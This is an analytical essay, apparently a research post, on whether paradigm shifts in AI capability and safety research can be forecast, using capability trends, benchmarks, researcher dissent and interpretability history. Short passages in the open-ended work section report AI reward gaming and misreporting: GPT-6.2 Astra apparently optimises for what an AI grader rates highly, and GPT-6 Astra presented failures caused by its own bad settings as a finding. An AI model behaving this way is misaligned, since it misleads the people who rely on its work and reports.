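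The formula also leaves out how long other paradigms lasted. Ptolemy's astronomy lasted about fourteen centuries, while recurrent networks were the standard for language for only a few years. Someone who regards the transformer as one in a series of network designs should expect it to be replaced sooner than someone who compares it to a scientific theory would, and its age doesn't show which comparison is right.

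Another objection is that calendar years are the wrong unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubles every five years and that the chance of a new paradigm depends on effort. The field would then need less than four years to repeat all the effort since 2017, so the median wait would fall from nine years to about four. But the easiest discoveries may already be gone. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, but that AI research has grown so fast that Lindy's law gives an upper bound on the wait.

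Lindy's law is probably not an upper bound. The extra researchers mostly work within the existing paradigm, and companies have the reasons Rush gave for staying with transformers. Alexander himself writes that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If so, the date of the next shift depends on when scaling stops working, and the transformer's age is little help in predicting that.

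AI systems may also speed up the search for a new paradigm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But these are mostly tasks with a clear goal, such as monitoring a training run, where the agents succeeded 79% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Current systems therefore speed up normal science more clearly than they help anyone find a new direction. That could bring a shift closer by using up the paradigm's solvable problems, or delay it by solving problems that would otherwise have caused a crisis.

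### Does progress keep its pace when the paradigm changes?

Alexander also argues that anyone interested in what AI will be able to do can skip the question of paradigms. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the alternatives they already know about, until one works and progress continues from the same point at the same rate. The record for aircraft speed partly supports him. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes it to three or four generations of technology, each taking over when the previous one reached its limit. But the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the 1970s, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

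The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 tests this claim, although it was a shift only in the narrow sense. The two best-known long-run measures of AI capability both cover that period.

One measure is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a January revision, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days since 2023 (sevenfold growth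 a year).

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The slower trend, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate would continue would have expected that score about three years later than it came.

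So progress continued, as Alexander would have predicted, but its speed more than doubled, which he would not have predicted. The speed-up was uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found an acceleration in three, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine learning problems and no outside tools, showed no change of pace, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

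### Did reasoning models cause the bend?

The timing is less clear than the speed-up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the bend in its index at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the release of o1-preview. But that analysis required the lines before and after the bend to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the estimated date would tend to be too early. In later analyses, Epoch dropped this requirement and found a jump.

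METR's data also show a rise that cannot be attributed to reasoning models. In the figures Epoch AI used, GPT-4 Turbo had a time horizon of about 7 minutes in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June, and its updated version reached 30 minutes in October. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 22 minutes in September.

Part of this rise may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through most of this easier range in 2024, when the trend seemed to accelerate. Epoch's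 index has a similar weakness, since its points have no natural size. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis suggests that the two measures may show the same acceleration because they share flaws.

### Bends without a new paradigm

A second acceleration seems to have begun in late 2025, and nobody has linked it to a new paradigm. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and attributed most of the change to AI doing research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems) adds that a research breakthrough might have started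 the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot properly check METR's explanation.

Acceleration is less clear in public models. By mid-August 2026, none had beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June, while Epoch AI's trend line had risen to 164.5. That is well within the usual scatter, but it doesn't indicate acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could explain them by a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

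Extrapolation can fail badly even over a few months. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers forecast the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. They expected 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes.

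Such extrapolations can also overestimate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared them with OpenAI's data on real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the METR trend implied. Older tests also cannot reliably measure the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

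A capability trend can therefore bend without a paradigm shift, so a bend is poor evidence of one. Alexander's advice still works as a rough default, since extrapolating from 2024 predicted 2026 much better than assuming a stall would have.

### How often technologies jump ahead

A new paradigm could in principle do far more than double the rate of progress. The research project AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, brought an extreme jump in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

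AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had at least one equal to a hundred years or more. There were 88 jumps in all, including 39 of at least a hundred years. Many of the jumps depended on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. When Grace (2020) counted only clear breaks from the past in the 37 trends then covered, she found ten events that produced jumps of over a hundred years and another five that produced jumps of ten to a hundred years.

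AI Impacts (2015) explains that the researchers chose trends they thought might contain large jumps, so these numbers are at most a loose upper bound for similar technologies and don't show that half of all technologies jump ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than about ten years' progress as rare. It finds the arguments that AI will be an exception unconvincing, but doesn't treat the question as settled. The counts are also per trend, not per year, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate when a jump will happen.

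AI's past shifts look small on this scale. When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, it scored about 4 points above the trend for earlier models, or roughly eight months of progress. AlexNet's jump was larger. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, and at that pace it would have reached 15.3% more than three years after AlexNet did. One year's improvement is very weak evidence of a trend, but even a large error in the estimate would leave AlexNet well short of a ten-year jump.

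### What a crisis signal would have to add

For a change as large as the transformer, the table gives a 32% chance by the end of 2035 when estimated from the rate of past changes, and 50% when estimated from age. A crisis signal that doubles the odds would raise the 32% to 48%, so a moderately good signal changes the estimate about as much as switching between these two simple formulas. A forecaster who switches formulas after seeing the signal could mistake one effect for the other.

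The signal also has to tell a forecaster more than the paradigm's age does. Complaints about a paradigm accumulate with time whether or not it is failing, so a forecaster should compare paradigms of the same age, some with the signal and some without. To raise Alexander's estimated chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years from 25% to 50%, the signal would have to be three times as common before such advances as at other times.

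To test whether a crisis signal improves forecasts, forecasters could record two probabilities of a shift for each three-year period, one based on the paradigm's age alone and one that also uses the signal, and compare their squared errors. Suppose the signal raises a forecast from 25% to 50%. If a shift occurs in that period, the squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.25, and if it doesn't, the error rises from 0.06 to 0.25. The signal improves the forecasts only if a shift follows it more than 37.5% of the time.

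## Does AI research show signs of crisis now?

As of December 2026, AI capability research, the work of making AI systems able to do more, shows several of Kuhn's signs of crisis. Prominent researchers say openly that larger language models will not be enough, and some have left big companies to build something else. But a field in crisis should be failing at its own problems, and language models are solving problems that were far beyond them two years ago.

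### Open dissent

Some of the best-known dissenters helped build the present paradigm. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* had encouraged scaling, argued in a 2025 interview that language models are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Sara Hooker, formerly of Google Brain and Cohere, used Kuhn's term in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), where she said that scaling "is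 actually going through a crisis" and that the transformer was dead.

Hooker, LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever object to different things. Hooker thinks making transformers bigger is no longer worthwhile, but she expects good results from reinforcement learning and from using more computing power when models run. LeCun objects to training networks to predict every word or pixel, Sutton to learning by imitation, and Sutskever to relying on size without new ideas. None of the four wants to give up neural networks, so their dissent is evidence about the next training method or network design, but little evidence that deep learning is ending.

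A change of mind is also more informative than a long-held opinion. LeCun has promoted alternatives for decades, according to Transformer, so he would probably criticize the paradigm whether or not it was in trouble. Sutskever's criticism is harder to dismiss because he had been one of scaling's most successful advocates. Louis Castricato, a less famous example, left his doctoral studies at Brown University after more than seven years of work on language models. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, quotes him as saying that the field had passed the point of "real fundamental LLM research" and that only applications were left.

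The field Castricato complains about sounds more like Kuhn's example of geometric optics than a field in crisis. Geometric optics ran out of research problems and became a tool for engineers. A researcher might find such a field as frustrating as a failing one, and leave it for the same kind of start-up.

Most of these critics also have a financial interest in their criticism. Hooker runs Adaption Labs, which is developing models that keep learning. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build world models, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Castricato founded Overworld. Their companies need investors to believe that the leading developers are missing something. The critics may still be right, and they may have started the companies because they already held this view. The leading developers have an even larger financial interest in the opposite view.

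### What a survey can and cannot add

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the results of a survey with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked about reaching AGI by "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The respondents chose to take part, and relatively few worked at the companies that do most of the scaling, so the result may be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which would be about four percentage points. The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who thought reasoning models were a new approach could give the same answer as someone who thought neural networks were hopeless.

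More importantly, the survey question was about the paradigm's final limit, while a crisis in Kuhn's sense concerns the problems researchers are working on now. An aircraft engineer in 1930 could have believed that propeller planes would never reach the speed of sound and still have expected ten more years of useful improvements to them. The survey would provide better evidence about a crisis if AAAI repeated it with the same wording, because a fall in confidence would be more informative than the level of confidence in any single survey.

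### People and money moving elsewhere

Willingness to try anything is easiest to see in the rush towards world models. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. LeCun's version uses a design called JEPA, which compresses what it observes and predicts a compressed description of what comes next. Given a video of a car passing a tree in the wind, a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf. JEPA can leave out the leaves and predict that the tree will stay while the car moves on. *Transformer* reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before.

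The term "world model" covers very different projects. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, sorts them into renderers, simulators and planners. Renderers produce convincing images, simulators faithfully represent the physical structure of a world, and planners predict what a robot should do. According to O'Brien, only renderers have much commercial use so far, and robots can't learn much from them. This variety suggests a field at an early stage, whose members haven't yet agreed on what a good result is.

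Investors have put billions of dollars into such alternatives, but O'Brien describes the commitments to leading language-model developers in trillions, perhaps a thousand times as much. Even a small share is useful to people with a new idea, since AlexNet needed only two graphics processors. But the difference shows that most investors still expect the present approach to be profitable. Google DeepMind develops world models alongside its language models, so some of this movement is diversification within the same companies.

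### Rivals that the paradigm absorbs

In 2025, the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States, looked for possible successors to today's AI methods. After holding roundtables with AI experts, Jensen, Danks and colleagues chose six research directions in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). The table compares each with what leading developers already do.

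| Direction | Main idea | Nearest thing in current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Combine neural networks with logic and explicit knowledge | Models write and run code, and use proof checkers |
| Neuromorphic AI | Build hardware that physically imitates nerve cells | None; leading models run on conventional chips |
| Embodied AI | Learn by acting in the physical world | General models can control some robots |
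| Multi-agent AI | Let many specialised agents cooperate | One model can direct hundreds of copies of itself |
| Human-centred AI | Design systems from the start to work with people socially | Developers train models on human ratings, but do not build them around social understanding |
| Quantum AI | Use quantum computers for tasks such as search and optimisation | None |

These directions do not amount to six signs of crisis. Jensen and colleagues required each one only to be possible, not likely, and said they were not trying to predict the future. They call an eventual paradigm shift "virtually inevitable" but its timing and nature far from certain. They were also arguing for government funding of long-term research, and that argument is easier to make if there are many promising directions.

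The rival directions are also not new. Engineers have built neuromorphic hardware for decades, and Rodney Brooks was arguing for embodied AI in the early 1990s. A list of rivals made in 2005 could have included most of them. To show that rivals are multiplying, someone would have to count active programmes each year using the same criteria.

Language models have taken over parts of at least three research directions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for an operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Jensen and colleagues had contrasted multi-agent AI with single large models, but here the team of agents is built from a large model.

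Kuhn's own sign was competing versions of the accepted paradigm, which is narrower than a list of alternatives. Network design has some competing versions, as developers combine transformers with other kinds of layer. Latent Space describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", a term for networks that pass data through some of the same layers more than once. But developers still agree on much else. They pre-train a large network, apply reinforcement learning and compare the results on many of the same tests. The variants change part of a shared method, and they differ less than the rival phlogiston theories of the 1770s did.

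### Arguments about what intelligence is

AI researchers are arguing about fundamentals too, but success has prompted much of the argument. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model is "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

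Physicists in Kuhn's examples examined their assumptions because their usual solutions had stopped working. But people are asking what AGI means partly because models keep passing the tests that were supposed to define it. Some dissenters do question basic assumptions, for example by asking whether intelligence requires a body. Researchers have argued about that since the field's early decades, whether or not the field was doing well, so the debate is a poor sign of a crisis at any particular time.

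### Puzzles the paradigm has solved

In AI research, the equivalent of a solved puzzle is a system that can do something earlier systems could not. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, is one of the clearest records of this. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. In November its successor scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

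Two details make the rise look somewhat steeper than it was. The exam included only questions that the models of the time got wrong, which lowered the first scores. The 2026 models could also use tools, such as a program for running code. Neither detail comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points in 22 months.

Mathematics provides even stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that in testing before that release, the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in Understanding AI, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge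 released the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2024, a critic could reasonably have said that systems trained to predict text would never do this.

AI has made large gains in areas where the paradigm's critics expected it to fail. Ptolemaic astronomers had no comparable successes before Copernicus. However, AI's successes are strongest on tasks such as mathematical proofs and exam questions, where answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks because developers can use the same kind of check during training. Any real anomalies are more likely to be in areas where answers are harder to check.

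### Learning after training

The most widely cited candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. A language model's weights are fixed when its developer releases it, so a user's correction goes only into the model's context, the text it can take into account while working. In a new conversation the model will make the same mistake unless someone supplies the correction again. Hooker compares this to a person who stays at secondary-school level for life.

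The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, but new training can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with a single weight shows why. Suppose it has learned one task for which the best weight is 2, and now trains on another for which the best weight is 6. If each step closes half the remaining distance, the weight moves to 4, then 5, then 5.5. With every step, the network gets better at the new task and worse at the old one, because nothing in the procedure protects what it learned before. Large networks have far more room to store both tasks, but ordinary training still has no general way to identify which weights to preserve.

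Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported a second problem in Nature in 2024. Networks they trained on a long series of image tasks gradually became worse at learning anything new. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about the same as a much simpler program without hidden layers. Dohare's team restored the networks' ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units. The loss of that ability is an anomaly for standard training methods, though the repair was a modest change to those methods.

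The problem of continual learning has not clearly shrunk. In July 2025, Jensen and colleagues listed it among the current paradigm's shortcomings. That October, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that AI agents could neither store long-term memories nor learn continually from experience, as quoted in Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, September 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, whose company Pathway sells an alternative to the transformer, calls transformers naturally ill-suited to learning from experience. Progress is hard to judge because continual learning has no standard benchmark comparable to Humanity's Last Exam.

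The inability to form lasting memories matters less in practice than it used to, though. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can both take in about a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once, which is enough for several long books. Agents can also write notes to a file and read them later. The operating-system project took eight days of continuous work, which would have seemed impossible for a system that cannot form lasting memories. Keeping notes is not the same as learning, and an agent that relies on them will probably be worse at a job that depends on habits nobody can write down. But developers have worked around this limit more than critics expected.

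### Learning from little experience

People can learn from few examples. Transformer gives the example of its own writer, who needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel before taking a driving test in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a learner driver has already spent about sixteen years watching the world move, with a brain shaped by evolution, and Waymo's cars did not need every one of those miles to become competent. But these corrections are unlikely to close such a large gap.

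Language models show a similar gap. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. Part of the difference goes toward extra knowledge, since the models know far more than any child, but the gap still suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

Once trained, models are much better at this. In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When the test appeared in March 2025, AI systems scored below 10%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90%, according to Journal du Net.

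The next version, ARC-AGI-3, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the new model. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, points out that OpenAI's comparison favours the new model because only that model could keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The foundation also cautioned that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Even so, learning from a few examples was one of the main things that critics said these networks could not do.

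Robotics tests LeCun's view in particular. RoboDojo measures how well a system controls a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% two months later, according to Hindustan Times. Fable 5.2 also outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots, including on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. Alex Albert of Anthropic concluded that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That conclusion is premature for real kitchens and streets, where objects slip and people get in the way, and some specialised systems still do better even in the simulation. But if general language models keep improving this fast, world-model companies may lose the area where their case looked strongest.

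The gap in learning from few examples is shrinking quickly for trained models in use, but there is much less sign of it shrinking for the training that produces them. Critics who say that models need too much data and defenders who point to ARC-AGI can both be right, because the critics are talking about training and the defenders about use.

### Open-ended work

A third weakness appears in work whose results can't be checked mechanically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiments with agents doing open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

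Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, tested models on its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to writing short research articles, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls that a failure, because a manager would reject or send back every piece of work.

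In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models can do. A proof checker would immediately catch a wrong step in mathematics, but no comparable program can detect that an experiment's result was caused by bad settings.

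In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard on any task, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the key findings.

The table sets these results beside two other tests of realistic work.

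| Test | Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own tasks | Average share of grading criteria met | 65% in October 2026 | About 82% in November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5% in October 2025 | 16.1% about eight months later |
| AA-Briefcase | Share of multi-week office projects that meet every criterion | – | 3% in June 2026 |

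The freelance figures come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and cover 240 real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. In the first round, Scale AI, which helped create the test, found that 45.6% of failed submissions fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or unusable. On AA-Briefcase, models work from thousands of scattered messages and files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the strongest models now meet the obvious requirements but miss details that require combining several sources.

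Whether the gap between models' exam and freelance performance is growing depends on how one measures it. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about three percentage points a month between January 2025 and November 2026. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, rose by less than two points a month, so the gap appears to be widening. But the odds of success doubled roughly every four months on the exam and every three months on the freelance projects, which suggests the gap is narrowing. The first freelance score represented only six successful projects, so neither freelance rate is precise. Models are nevertheless getting better at both kinds of work.

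Present methods might not work well for open-ended tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A computer can score a proof, but a floor plan or a research proposal needs a human or AI judge, and AI judges are still unreliable. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as human evaluators did. One submission included an attractive picture of a building, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was flawed. Training with such a judge could teach AI models to produce work that only looks good.

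Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks this has already happened. He finds GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at extremely hard problems, poor at working out what a user wants, and very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Its unchanged score on Epoch's tasks fits that description. But Fable 5.2 improved a great deal on the same tasks using the same general approach, and the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index at least ranked the models correctly, which may be enough for some kinds of training. If one company can make that much progress within the paradigm, the difficulty still looks more like a puzzle than an anomaly.

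The same weakness matters for AI research itself. OpenAI asked its researchers who had contributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training said people had contributed all of them, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agent at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

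Kuhn expected researchers in a crisis to isolate the anomaly and describe it more and more precisely, but in AI research the reverse may be happening. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. "Weak at open-ended work" covers many different failures, and researchers can solve some of them without solving the others. Epoch, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt.

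### Limits on data, power and chips

Even a paradigm without serious anomalies may be approaching a limit. The scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 implies that halving a model's loss takes about a million times as much computing power. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, an increase of that size will take between eight and nine years.

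The cost would become absurd well before then. Suppose that the largest run costs $1 billion today and that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. After five years, a run that had kept up the fivefold growth would cost

$1 billion × (5 / 1.4)⁵ ≈ $580 billion

These inputs are illustrative, but more cautious ones delay the problem by only a few years. Jensen and colleagues also point to the limited supply of high-quality data and to rising energy consumption. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power, chips and data would allow training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. Training runs could therefore still grow considerably, but not indefinitely at the recent rate.

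These limits only partly fit Constant's idea of a presumptive anomaly, in which science predicts that a working technology will fail or that a very different one would do better. A shortage of chips would slow progress, but existing models would keep working. Developers would also have more reason to look for efficient methods, which may well be improvements to the transformer. For example, developers responded to the predicted shortage of text by adding reinforcement learning, in which models generate much of their own practice material, rather than abandoning language models. Efficiency is also improving fast. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of thirteen each year.

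The amount of training data needed comes closer to Constant's definition. People learn from perhaps a hundred-thousandth as much text, with brains that run on about 20 watts, so such learning is physically possible. A shortage of data would therefore limit the present approach in an area where a very different one could in principle do better. However, the human example doesn't provide a design, as the aerodynamic theory of the 1920s did. Engineers who doubted the propeller had calculations in favour of the gas turbine, but nobody has comparable calculations for a system that learns like a child.

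### The likelier reading

The evidence suggests that AI research is in a productive period of normal science, with unusually prominent dissenters. Some researchers are discontented and some are experimenting with alternatives, but this has been true for most of the time that deep learning has dominated the field, including the years of its greatest successes. The field has not split over competing versions of deep learning, and two of the three candidate anomalies are shrinking at least in part. Continual learning is the best candidate for a lasting anomaly, because developers have mostly worked around it instead of solving it.

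Several developments would make a crisis more likely:

- Two successive generations of models, from more than one leading developer, bring no improvement on human-graded tests of open-ended work despite much higher spending.
- Agents with long contexts and notes stop improving at jobs that last for months, and developers cannot fix this by retraining them.
- Researchers who still work for the leading developers, and have no rival product, begin to say in large numbers that the approach is failing.
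- A leading developer moves most of its computing power to a different approach before that approach has overtaken language models.

None of these has clearly happened. GPT-6.2 Astra's flat score on Epoch's tasks is a small step towards the first, but it reflects only one update from one company, tested on 11 tasks.

A rival approach could also replace deep learning without any signs of crisis. If a small company's world model beat the best language models on a shared test by a margin like AlexNet's, researchers would probably switch to it quickly, even if they were satisfied with their current methods. The absence of a crisis is therefore better evidence that deep learning is healthy than that it is safe from replacement.

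## Can changes in AI safety methods be seen coming?

A field needs a paradigm before it can have a crisis. Many people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, think the field doesn't have one yet. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, defines the term as lacking a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. The page applies the term to alignment in general and to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Researchers do broadly agree on which problems they want a paradigm for.

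Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a piece of work is progress at all. By contrast, specialists in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to compute, know what counts as a result, such as a faster algorithm or a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain limit.

If alignment has no paradigm, its researchers cannot lose confidence in one, so Kuhn's idea of a crisis does not apply, but the field would still show his symptoms of crisis. Kuhn wrote that researchers without a paradigm often debate methods and standards, and that a field in crisis looks similar, except that its members disagree about less. An observer looking for these symptoms in alignment would therefore find rival schools and arguments about fundamentals every year, so finding them would not help predict a change.

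In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that one part of safety research already has a paradigm. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts, and he argues that it took nearly all its ideas from neuroscience and early work on neural networks. For example, researchers switch off part of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling part of a brain. Within this paradigm Sharkey finds smaller ones, which he calls waves. Researchers studied individual neurons from about 2012 to 2021, and combinations of neurons after that.

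Sharkey admits that interpretability could still count as pre-paradigmatic if one treats it as a branch of machine learning. A reader replied that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic probably just mean it has no good paradigm. But by 2024 interpretability researchers shared a main tool, the sparse autoencoder. Its decline is recent enough that we can check what observers could have known beforehand.

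### The rise of sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number, called its activation. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network.

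The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Two neurons can hold three concepts, for instance, if the combinations are these:

- cat: (1, 0)
- bridge: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tuesday: (−0.5, −0.87)

A concept's strength is the sum of each activation times the matching number in the concept's pair, with negative totals counted as zero. When only "cat" is present, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which becomes zero. When "cat" and "bridge" are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept scores only about 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if few concepts are present at once. But someone who looked only at the second neuron would see it rise for bridges and fall for Tuesdays, and might reasonably give up on interpreting it.

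A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then uses those features to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

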